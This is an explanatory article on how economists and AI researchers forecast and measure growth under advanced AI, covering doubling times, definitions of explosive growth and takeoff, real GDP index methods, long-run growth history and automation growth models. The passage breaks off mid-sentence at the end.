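# Predicting and measuring how fast the world would change with advanced AI

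## How rates of growth and change are expressed and calculated

Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree widely about how much AI will add to economic growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts published since the release of ChatGPT. Their estimates for the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year, on top of the growth that would have happened anyway. If that baseline growth is 2% a year, the lowest estimate implies an economy that grows at 2.1% a year and is 23% larger after ten years. The highest implies one that grows at 32% a year and ends up sixteen times as large.

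Many of the high forecasts assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Forecasters with high and low estimates alike mostly state their results in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year, or in gross world product (GWP), the total for all countries. They use "real" figures, which statisticians have adjusted to remove price changes. Growth rates are simple to calculate, but real GDP is harder to construct, and when the prices of some goods fall very quickly, the choice of formula can change the measured growth rate severalfold.

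### Growth rates, doubling times and acceleration

A growth rate is the change in a quantity over a period, divided by its value at the start. Growth compounds, so a steady rate g (written as a fraction, 0.03 for 3%) multiplies output by (1 + g)ⁿ over n years. The doubling time follows from setting this equal to two:

T = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

If output grows 3% a year, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, it doubles in about 23 years. At 30%, it doubles in about 2.6 years. A common shortcut, given in MDWiki's *Doubling time*, is to divide 70 by the percentage rate. This works well at 3% (23.3 years) but less well at 30% (2.3 years), because it relies on an approximation that holds only for small rates.

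| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years | Years of 2% growth with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | 10 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | 15 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | 48 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times | 92 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | 132 |

The last column expresses a high growth rate as the number of years of progress "compressed" into a decade, a popular way to make such rates vivid. Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection*, a debate between an economist and an AI researcher, applies this to output per person, which grew at about 2% a year over the 20th century. Ten years of 20% growth multiply output per person by 6.2, an increase that would take 92 years at 2%. Clancy rounds this to 90 years of technological progress, enough to get from covered wagons to rocket ships. The conversion is exact for output, but extending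 it to technology assumes that another sixfold rise in output per person would bring a comparable amount of invention.

Acceleration means that the growth rate itself rises. Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate, so an economy that grows 2% a year forever is growing exponentially, although in everyday speech "exponential" often just means fast. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* gives the example of a virus whose carriers double in number every week, which is a constant growth rate of 100% a week. Super-exponential growth has a rising rate, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

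The usual mathematical form of super-exponential growth is hyperbolic. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write it as

dY/dt ∝ Yᶜ, with c > 1

where Y is output. Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is proportional to Yᶜ⁻¹, so a bigger economy grows faster. (With c = 1 the rate is constant and growth is exponential.) Each doubling time is shorter than the last by a factor of 2ᶜ⁻¹. With c = 2 doubling times halve: 24 years, then 12, 6, 3 and so on. These numbers add up to 48, so the equation has output going to infinity within 48 years. No real economy can do that, and anyone who uses such a curve has to suppose that something bends it before the end.

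A jump from 3% growth to a steady 30% would be an acceleration followed by ordinary exponential growth. Growth can therefore be very fast without following a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time, although the two ideas are often discussed together.

### Explosive growth and takeoff

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as real gross world product in some year exceeding 130% of its maximum over all previous years. If the previous year was the peak, this means growth of more than 30%, about ten times today's rate. Comparing output with its previous maximum keeps recoveries from counting. If a catastrophe cut world output from 100 to 60 and it rose to 90 the next year, it would have grown by 50%, but the growth would not be explosive because output would have to exceed 130.

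Definitions in this literature differ in ways that matter when comparing probabilities. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu asks for at least ten times the average annual growth rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Clancy takes this to mean 20% a year, based on growth of 2% per person. Another definition sets a higher bar of 30% but requires only a single year of such growth. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, by Kokotajlo, reports that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra defines "transformative AI" as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Cotra's definition therefore concerns what AI could do, and actual growth may lag well behind that.

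Other definitions concern the path of growth. AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI having a modest influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the two intervals could overlap, nearly every one-year doubling would count as part of a slow takeoff, because output would also have doubled over the four years ending at the same time.

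Even a takeoff that Christiano calls slow would involve rapid growth. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year, about six times the recent rate, and doubling in one year requires 100%. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes his definition alongside an older one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition could easily be moderate by Bostrom's.

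The researcher Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* quantifies Christiano's idea as the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If world output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. A constant ratio of 2 gives the hyperbolic curve with c = 2. Davidson also reports the time the world takes to go from 5% annual growth to 20%, which is easier to picture, though he concedes that both endpoints are arbitrary.

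One objection to Christiano's definition is that gradual progress in AI could still fail his test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and points out that the AI part may be too small to notice until shortly before it dominates. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows at 3%. Both parts grow at constant rates, but after about four and a half years total output begins its first one-year doubling, when it is only 67% larger than it was four years before. By Christiano's definition this is a fast takeoff. The classification also depends on how often output is measured. With only annual figures, the same path counts as slow, because output doubles between year one and year five, and the first doubling between consecutive annual figures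 is from year five to year six.

Davidson accepts that GDP can lag behind or diverge from AI capabilities, so he gives more weight to the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate. He keeps GDP as a measure of impact because it correlates with military power, technological progress and productive capacity. Explosive growth is defined by output, so it has no such alternative measure. Erdil and Besiroglu define it using output as statistical agencies measure it, under conditions at least as good as in today's leading economies, with new products included and samples taken often enough.

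### How statisticians calculate real GDP

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American national accounts, starts with spending in current dollars and adjusts it for price changes, as its *Estimating Methods* (2023) describes. For most detailed categories of spending, the agency has data on dollars but not on physical quantities, so it divides the dollars by a price index for that category, called a deflator. If people spend $14 on something whose price has risen 12% since the reference year, real spending is $14 ÷ 1.12 = $12.50. The price indices generally adjust for quality, so a better product at the same price counts as a price cut and therefore as more real output.

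Combining the categories is harder. Suppose an economy spends $100 on computers and $900 on haircuts. The number of computers sold then rises tenfold while their price falls to a tenth of what it was, and haircuts stay the same. Spending is still $100 on computers and $1,000 in total, so it doesn't show how much the economy has grown.

At the old prices, the new computers are worth $1,000 and the haircuts $900. Output has gone from $1,000 to $1,900, a rise of 90%. Economists call this a Laspeyres index. At the new prices, the original computers would have cost only $10, so output has gone from $910 to $1,000, a rise of 9.9%. This is a Paasche index. In symbols, with p for prices, q for quantities, and 0 and 1 for the two dates:

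Laspeyres = Σp₀q₁ ÷ Σp₀q₀

Paasche = Σp₁q₁ ÷ Σp₁q₀

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

Neither set of prices is a better basis for the calculation than the other. The Fisher index, named after the economist Irving Fisher, is the geometric mean of the two results, here √(1.900 × 1.099) = 1.445, or growth of 44.5%. Multiplying the Fisher quantity index by the matching Fisher price index gives exactly the change in spending. In the example, prices fall 30.8% on the Fisher measure, and 1.445 × 0.692 = 1, because total spending stayed at $1,000.

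We get a fourth answer if the change happens gradually and people spend 10% of their money on computers throughout. At every moment, the economy's growth rate is then 10% of the growth rate of computers plus 90% of the growth rate of haircuts, which is zero. Over the whole period, output rises by about 26% (10⁰·¹ ≈ 1.26). The Törnqvist index, which weights the logarithmic growth of each category by its average share of spending at the two dates, gives the same figure in this case.

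| Method | Measured growth |
|---|---|
| Old prices (Laspeyres) | 90% |
| New prices (Paasche) | 9.9% |
| Geometric mean (Fisher) | 44.5% |
| Spending shares applied continuously | 26% |

The choice of prices usually matters far less. In the example economy of apples and oranges in Boston University's *Essentials of Economics in Context* (2020), growth is 20% or 25% depending on which year's prices one uses, and the Fisher index gives 22.5%. The gap widens when one price changes a lot relative to the others, as computer prices did. In *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, Whelan (2000) calculated US growth in 1998 using the prices of several earlier years: 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. The figure at 1970 prices is above the 30% threshold, although nobody noticed explosive growth in 1998.

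Using old prices raises measured growth because the goods whose output grows fastest tend to be the ones whose prices fall, and old prices give those goods more weight. Landefeld and Parker explain in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth* that this "substitution bias" causes fixed-price measures to overstate growth after the base year and usually understate it before. Until 1996 the BEA used fixed prices and moved the base year forward about every five years. Each move revised past growth rates, and the agency's handbook describes the practice as "rewriting economic history".

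Since 1996 the BEA has used a chained index instead. It calculates a Fisher index between each pair of adjacent years and multiplies the results together, so growth in any year depends only on the prices of that year and the year before. If the change in the computer example happens evenly over ten years, the number of computers rises 26% a year and their price falls 21% a year. Chained year by, year, the Laspeyres index then gives total growth of 29% and the Paasche index 23%, compared with 90% and 9.9% when calculated in a single step. The chained Fisher index gives 26.1%, almost the same as the continuous calculation.

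So the interval between links has to be short relative to the speed of change. If the tenfold change took place within a single year, an annual Fisher index would show growth of 44.5%, while one with many links inside the year would show close to 26%. Only the first figure is above the threshold for explosive growth. The interval hardly matters for an economy like today's, but it could determine whether growth counted as explosive in one where important prices fell by 90% in a year. The BEA does calculate quarterly links, though it adjusts them to agree with the annual index.

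When real GDP is chained, its components no longer add up to the total. In an example from Whelan, US real GDP grew 3.8% a year from 1996 to 1998, and subtracting real computer output leaves growth of only 2.1%, which would imply that computers produced almost half of the growth. The subtraction is invalid because it values computers at the much higher prices of 1992, then the base year, while chained GDP values them at current prices. A better method is to multiply the growth rate of computer output by computers' share of current-dollar GDP and subtract the result from total growth. Estimates of how much recent growth comes from AI require the same care.

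### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Some forecasts concern productivity and not output. Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. It can rise because technology improves, or simply because each worker has more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital don't explain. To calculate it one needs a formula for how inputs produce output, and a standard one, which Erdil and Besiroglu also use, is

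Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

where L is labour, K is capital, A is TFP and α is the weight of labour, which they set at 0.7. For small changes, output growth is then the growth of A plus 0.7 times the growth of labour plus 0.3 times the growth of capital. If output grows 3%, hours worked 1% and capital 3%, labour productivity grows about 2%, and TFP grows 3 − 0.7 − 0.9 = 1.4%. Since economists obtain TFP by subtraction, any error in measuring output or inputs ends up in it too.

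Output can grow very fast without any growth in TFP. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, TFP (A) stays constant, but output still grows by more than 30% a year if AI workers are cheap enough to build, because investment can then increase labor (L) by building more of them.

Comparing forecasts across these measures requires care with units. AI Frontiers compares the economist Daron Acemoglu's projection of a 0.71% gain in US productivity with scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek in which GDP grows by up to 18% a year, and calls the difference 25-fold. But Acemoglu's figure is a total for ten years, or about 0.07% a year, so the annual rates differ by a factor of more than 200. His figure also describes a rise in the level of productivity. Once such a gain is complete, growth can return to its old rate, leaving the economy permanently a little richer.

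## What long-run economic history shows about acceleration

Growth of 3% a year seems ordinary today, but for most of history the world economy took centuries or millennia to double. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, combined estimates of population and income per person into a series for gross world product. His figures imply these average growth rates:

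| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 950 years |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% | 220 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 82 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–2019 | 3.9% | 18 years |

In the long-run record of output, the last growth rate is about 800 times the first. The rise was uneven, with output growing more slowly in the first millennium CE than in the five millennia before it. Some of the growth since 1950 came from poorer countries catching up with richer ones. In the United States, output per person has grown about 1.7% a year since 1820, and that rate has changed very little. So the long-run record seems to support a forecast of further acceleration, while the US record seems to support one of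 continued growth at about the same rate.

### Population and ideas

One explanation for the acceleration starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more ideas for everyone to use. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this with the Malthusian assumption that population grows until income per person falls back to a fixed level.

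With land fixed, Kremer writes output as Y = A × p^α, where A is technology, p is population and α is less than one. Since income per person always returns to the same level, better technology leads only to more people, and population grows at 1/(1 − α) times the rate of technology. Technology in turn grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two together gives

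growth rate of p = g × p ÷ (1 − α)

Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate. This is a hyperbolic curve with c = 2, in population instead of output.

Kremer compared population size with population growth across 37 periods between 1 million BCE and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with growth about 0.52 percentage points faster, with a standard error of 0.03. The fitted line passed close to zero, so growth was roughly proportional to population, as the equation requires. If technology advanced at a constant rate regardless of population, population size would not predict population growth.

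Kremer's other test uses regions that lost contact with one another when the ice age ended and rising seas flooded the land bridges. If population drives invention, the largest region should have had the most advanced technology in 1500. The Old World did, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of land area. Four regions would fall into that order by chance one time in 24. This is modest evidence, because the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. Kremer's equation also predicts the ranking better than the size of the differences between regions. When he calibrated it to the Old World, it implied 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, against an estimated 0.36.

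### A sequence of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fits the same history with a few long periods, or modes, of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last, instead of a hyperbola. In his preferred model, world output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, which became dominant around 4900 BCE. Under industry, it would double every 6.3 years once the transition was complete. The model allows old and new modes to complement each other, so a transition can take centuries. A simpler version, which adds up four separate exponentials, gives industry a doubling time of 15 years and needs an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years to fit the period between farming and industry.

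Hanson then asks how fast a further mode would be if it sped up growth by as much as earlier ones did. In his preferred model, each mode grew more than 100 times faster than its predecessor, with the growth of animal brains serving as the predecessor to the hunting mode. Dividing the latest mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by the three past ratios gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The simpler version of the model gives between a few weeks and four years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson writes of "days, not years" and says that the data suggest this only "weakly".

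Three ratios are a very small sample, and one of them compares brain size with economic output. The preferred model has also predicted growth poorly since he published it. It puts the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020, when growth should have been halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5% a year. Actual growth was closer to 3%. If the industrial mode had ended after multiplying output by as much as hunting or farming did, a faster mode would have replaced it in 1976 or 1996.

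### A hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman returned to the idea of continuous acceleration but used output instead of population and allowed for chance events. Informally, his model is

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

where s reflects how much output people reinvest, δ is depreciation and B, which plays the part of c − 1 in the hyperbolic equation, measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. A plague or a lucky invention changes output, which then changes all later growth, so a random event can bring takeoff forward or delay it by thousands of years.

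Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using data from 10,000 BCE onwards, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. When he simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point, actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles. When he ran the model forward from 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Using other data moved that date to between 2041 and 2060. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of at least 30% by 2043.

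The model fits the past two centuries less well. To check whether each observation was surprising, Roodman refitted the model using only earlier data. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Observations since 1960 have been low relative to the forecasts, and Coefficient Giving's plain-language account of the work highlights the four low values since 1990.

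Ignoring shocks and depreciation, a hyperbola with B = 0.55 that diverges in 2047 would be growing at 6.5% a year in 2019, but world output grew only about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. Adding those 19 years of data also moved Roodman's median forecast date from 2031 to 2047. With an alternative set of historical income estimates, the median date was 2022, which has already passed.

Roodman interprets the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory implies, not as a literal forecast. He thinks the economy could collapse as well as explode. When he changed his model to include natural resources that economic activity depletes, a simulated economy grew rapidly and then shrank to almost nothing.

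### Why growth stopped accelerating

Kremer's feedback works only if extra output leads to more people. At first it did, but as countries became richer, parents began to have fewer children. Economists have several explanations for this "demographic transition". For example, higher wages mean that parents give up more income when they spend time on children, and the growing value of education encourages them to invest more in each child. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. If growth still rose by 0.52 percentage points per billion people, as Kremer estimated, today's population of about 8 billion would be growing at more than 4% a year.

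The slowdown is compatible with a fuller version of his model, in which population takes time to respond to income and grows faster as income rises only up to a certain level. Technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so people become richer. Once their income passes that level, they have fewer children, which ends the acceleration.

Slower population growth affects technology too. Following the economist Charles Jones, Kremer generalises his research equation to

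growth rate of A = g × p^ψ ÷ A^(1−φ)

If φ is less than one, each percentage improvement in technology takes more research than the last. Technology can then grow at a constant rate only if p^ψ grows as fast as A^(1−φ), so technology grows ψ/(1 − φ) times as fast as population. Kremer finds that ψ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4 would match both the historical acceleration and modern growth. With these values, population growth of 1% a year supports technological growth of 2%. If population growth halves, technological growth eventually halves too, and if population stops growing, technological growth falls toward zero.

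In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that growth theory and the demographic transition together explain both the long acceleration in growth and the 150 years of steady growth in the richest countries. If AI systems could do research, more output could once again fund more researchers, whose ideas could raise output further.

American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person hardly changed. Roodman concludes that there is no simple theory of steady growth, and that steady growth could be a temporary departure from the longer trend. A possible reply is that ideas cross borders, so American growth depends on the number of researchers worldwide. That number can keep rising for a long time as more people get an education and a larger share of them work in research, though the share cannot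 rise forever.

### How historians estimate early output

Before 1500, the output series mostly reflects population. Roodman assumes an income of $400 a year per person in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 dollars, which is the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate of subsistence. He uses Maddison's income estimates for the years 1 and 1000, and fills in the other dates by assuming that income moved with population. So only two of the 21 observations before 1500 in his preferred sample have their own income estimates. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, population in the series grows 110-fold, while income per person rises by 56%.

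This method can get the direction of change wrong. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because the survivors had more land each. But in Roodman's series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, because population fell. DeLong (1998), whose estimates Hanson used, filled in early incomes from the relationship between population growth and income in the 19th and early 20th centuries. His method shows a substantial rise in income per person between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison's later estimates show a small fall.

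The population figures are uncertain too. Most come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who used sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses for dates after about 200 BCE, and archaeology and anthropology for earlier ones. They wrote of their early figures that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman uses error ranges of ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for the year 1 and ±25% for 1700. Published estimates usually agree more closely than this, partly because authors copied one another. Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for his estimates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

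Estimates of ancient population sometimes differ by more than a factor of ten. For 4000 BCE, McEvedy and Jones give 7 million people, while a series by Edward Deevey, which Kremer reproduces in an appendix, gives 86.5 million. In Deevey's series, population grew more than six times faster between 8000 and 4000 BCE than over the next four millennia, the opposite of a steady acceleration. Yet when Kremer ran his regression on Deevey's figures, he got almost the same coefficient, 0.522 instead of 0.524. The large modern values evidently determine the result, so it is robust to errors in the ancient data but is weak evidence about ancient growth.

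### Smooth curve or industrial break

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued more broadly against the hyperbola in a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He argued that the early data are too poor to show that growth accelerated continuously, and that there may instead have been one large transition, from slow growth before industrialisation to much faster growth after it. If so, a bigger economy does not automatically grow faster, and another acceleration would need its own cause.

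Roodman's forecasting errors fit this account quite well. His forecasts were too low three times in a row and then too high several times, as one would expect if growth jumped to a new level and stayed there. Kremer also found a break around 1800 when he ended his data in 1960, though not in the full sample. Research on productivity also points to steps, but more than one. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between these steps, percentage growth slowly declines. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) again favours this pattern over exponential growth.

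Kremer replies that growth had increased long before the factories. In his data, population grew less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BCE, 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and 0.073% a year from then until 1600. When he gives more weight to longer periods, in which short-run fluctuations average out, the link between population and growth is statistically significant in every sample that ends after 4000 BCE. Random errors in the data should also hide the link rather than create it, because underestimating population at one date makes the growth that follows look too fast.

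These replies make it hard to argue that growth was constant before 1800, but they don't show that it followed a smooth hyperbola. A few separate jumps would produce a similar pattern in such sparse data. Either way, the growth rate has risen greatly in the past, so the last two centuries are a poor guide to the highest rate possible. A hyperbola would also predict the timing of future acceleration, but the evidence for that prediction is much weaker.

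### British growth during the Industrial Revolution

Historians have had trouble measuring the acceleration even in Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began. In *British Economic Growth* (1962), Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output grew about 3% a year between 1801 and 1831, or 1.6% per person. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Nick Crafts and Knick Harley lowered these figures to about 2% and 0.5%. Output per person rises by about 61% over thirty years at the older rate and 16% at the newer one.

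The dispute was largely about weights and price indices. Cotton production grew very fast, but most people still worked in farming, building, domestic service and traditional crafts, where productivity rose slowly if at all. An industry that makes up 2% of the economy and grows 10% a year adds only 0.2 percentage points to total growth. An index that gives cotton too much weight therefore overstates how fast the whole economy grew.

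If Crafts and Harley are right, British output per person grew by half a percent a year in the three decades before 1831, so even perfect national accounts would have shown slow growth. War and bad harvests could easily have hidden a trend that small in any given year. World output grew less than 1% a year even between 1820 and 1870. Low aggregate growth in the first decades of a new technology is therefore weak evidence that its eventual effect will be small.

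Some narrower measures sped up before world output did. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output was doubling roughly once a century. Journals are easy to pick out as an early sign in hindsight, but Hanson also points out that parts of the economy often grow much faster than the whole, and nearly all of these slow down before they change the overall growth rate.

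## Growth models in which automation makes growth explosive

In Kremer's model, higher output leads to a larger population, but this feedback broke down when richer parents stopped having more children. Under full automation, AI and robots could produce everything people buy, including more AI and robots, without human labour. An economy could then enlarge its workforce by spending money on it, as it already does with machines. This would replace the old feedback with one that doesn't depend on births.

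Economists have modelled three ways automation could speed up growth. Machines could build more machines. Copied AI workers could bring back the increasing returns that drove growth in Kremer's account. AI systems could take over research and improve technology faster. Each has its own conditions, and an economy could meet the conditions for some but not others.

### Machines that build machines

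Suppose machines do all the work and nothing else is scarce. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines:

Y = A × K

K is the value of the machines and A is what a dollar's worth of them produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theoretical literature, interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people reinvest a share s of output, and a share d of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate

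growth = sA − d

and output grows with it. Take s = 0.25 and d = 0.05. With A = 0.4, the economy grows 5% a year. With A = 1.4, it grows 30%. In the first case a machine needs two and a half years to produce its own value, and in the second it needs less than nine months. Neither case involves any new technology. If technology does improve and A rises, growth accelerates.

In today's economy A is much lower. Erdil and Besiroglu use US figures for 2019, when output was about $20 trillion and capital was worth $70 trillion. That makes A about 0.29, even with 180 million workers helping to produce the output. So for growth to become explosive, machines have to do every job cheaply, not just be able to do it.

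Erdil and Besiroglu count AI systems as labour in their standard production function. Since labour has a weight of 0.7, the best policy puts 70% of investment into AI workers and 30% into other capital. Growth is again sA − d, but A now depends on the price of an AI worker. To estimate that price, they take the AI researcher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and assume that software will become as efficient as the brain. At 2023 hardware prices, an AI worker would then cost about $15,000. An average American worker produces about $111,000 a year, so it would quickly pay for itself. With a saving rate of 20%, their model gives growth of 30% a year before depreciation.

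The result depends heavily on that price, as putting other values into the same model shows:

| Cost of one AI worker | Basis | A | Growth at 20% saving, before depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Central brain estimate | 1.5 | 30% |
| $115,000 | The same, plus a $100,000 robot body | 0.36 | 7% |
| $150,000 | Brain estimate ten times higher | 0.30 | 6% |

Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the cost of robots, though they mention that an advanced industrial robot typically costs $100,000. Not every AI worker would need a robot body, and robots would probably get cheaper as factories made more of them. They also accept that explosive growth looks unlikely at current prices if the higher estimate of the brain's computation is right, which Carlsmith considers possible. But hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years, and if that continues, the computation would cost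 a sixteenth as much in ten years.

Depreciation matters more than their headline calculation implies. They ignore it at first, then say that losing 30% of the stock each year would raise the required saving rate to 40%. A depreciation rate close to that seems realistic, because their price estimate assumes that a chip lasts three years. If AI workers wear out that fast and other capital loses 5% a year, 30% growth requires a saving rate of about 36%. Some East Asian countries have saved that much, but Western countries usually haven't.

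People might also save less once they are rich. Trammell and Korinek show that this would not prevent acceleration under standard assumptions about preferences. The interest rate equals the return on machines, so if A keeps rising, the reward for saving rises too, and people postpone more of their consumption. Saving could fall fast enough to stop the acceleration only if people's willingness to trade consumption now for consumption later fell toward zero as they got richer.

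Rising wages could lead to full automation even without much progress in robotics. In another model in Trammell and Korinek's review, a robot is worth building once it would earn more than the same money invested in ordinary equipment. With the 2019 American figures, a machine that could replace an average worker breaks even at a price of about $900,000, if it wears out no faster than other capital. But an economy of such machines would have an A of only 0.09 and grow less than 2% a year. Automation can therefore be profitable long before it is cheap enough to produce explosive growth.

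The formula also assumes that machines can make everything. Suppose instead that they can make all capital goods, but consumer goods still need human workers. Suppose also that a fixed third of the income from producing consumer goods goes to the owners of the machines. Trammell and Korinek show that consumption then grows a third as fast as the stock of machines. If that stock grew 30% a year, consumption would grow only 10%.

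### How quickly factories and robots could multiply

Another way to estimate A is to use input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, such as the steel and electricity that go into a machine tool. From these tables, one can calculate how fast a whole industrial economy could copy itself if labour cost nothing. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a physicist who made this calculation gives a doubling time of roughly a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. He doesn't think scarce raw materials are a hard barrier, though thermodynamics limits how fast physical production can expand.

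To double every year with 5% depreciation, an economy needs an A of 1.05 if it reinvests all its output and 4.2 if it reinvests a quarter. An estimate of how fast factories can copy themselves is therefore an upper limit on economic growth, which the economy approaches only if people consume very little of what the factories make.

Actual robot production is growing much more slowly than this on average. *How fast could robot production scale up?*, from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, finds an average doubling time of about three years across all types of robot, or growth of 26% a year. Humanoid robot production grew much faster, doubling every six months between 2022 and 2025, but manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

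Few robot parts limit production. The main one that does is the high-precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Epoch AI estimates that the current supply of reducers would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year. If production kept doubling every six months, it would reach that limit in two and a half years. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the limit, and they would have to, because building one robot for every American worker would take more than three centuries at 500,000 a year.

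These trends show how fast factories run by people can expand a small industry. They don't measure A, because the robots do little of the work of making more robots.

### Increasing returns when workers can be copied

A second mechanism makes growth accelerate instead of settling at a high constant rate. If a company builds an exact copy of a factory, with the same machines and equally capable workers, it should produce twice as much without having to reinvent anything. Economists call this the replication argument, and it implies constant returns to physical inputs. So if the economy doubles its physical inputs and also improves its technology, output more than doubles.

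Today this does not lead to runaway growth because one of the physical inputs, labour, doesn't increase when people invest more. Adding machines without adding workers brings diminishing returns. AI workers would remove this limit. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same point to answer the objection that electricity, cars and computers didn't accelerate growth in rich countries, arguing that none of those inventions let investors buy more of the economy's most important input.

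They write the fully automated economy as

Y = A × K^β

where K now includes AI workers as well as machines, and β measures returns to physical inputs. With β = 1 this is the self-reproducing economy again, and any steady improvement in A makes it accelerate. If β is below one, because land or something else does not expand, machines alone can't sustain growth. Whether growth accelerates then depends on how much better technology people get for additional spending on research.

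Trammell and Korinek work out a case in which a fixed amount of land receives 5% of income, so β = 0.95. If technology improves at a constant rate, growth no longer accelerates, but output grows 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times as fast as technology. Without automation, and with capital receiving a third of income, the multiple is only 1.5. Technological progress of 1% a year would therefore support output growth of 20% a year instead of 1.5%. The calculation holds the pace of research fixed, so it leaves out any effect of greater research spending on growth.

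### Automated research and diminishing returns

Erdil and Besiroglu use a version of the research equation that Kremer adapted from Jones, with spending in place of population:

growth rate of A ∝ I^λ ÷ A^φ

where I is spending on research. If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work. The term A^φ represents diminishing returns over time, as A^(1−φ) does in Kremer's version. The ratio r = λ/φ says how much technological growth the economy gets for each percentage point of growth in research.

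Suppose output, physical inputs and research spending all grow at the same steady rate g. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, I^λ has to rise as fast as A^φ, so A grows at r × g. Physical inputs contribute β × g. Output therefore grows at (r + β) × g, which equals g only if r + β = 1. If the sum is greater than one, reinvesting each percentage point of extra output produces more than another percentage point, and growth accelerates. If it is less than one, each round of growth is smaller than the last.

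Erdil and Besiroglu take their value of r, about 0.32 for the US economy, from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) measured how much research it takes to keep productivity growing. At that value, once technology is twice as productive, it takes nearly nine times as much research to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. Even so, growth accelerates as long as β is above 0.68. The replication argument implies that β should be about 1, and Trammell and Korinek's example with land gives 0.95.

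Passing this threshold doesn't mean that growth reaches 30% soon. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's derivation, the growth rate rises at least in proportion to

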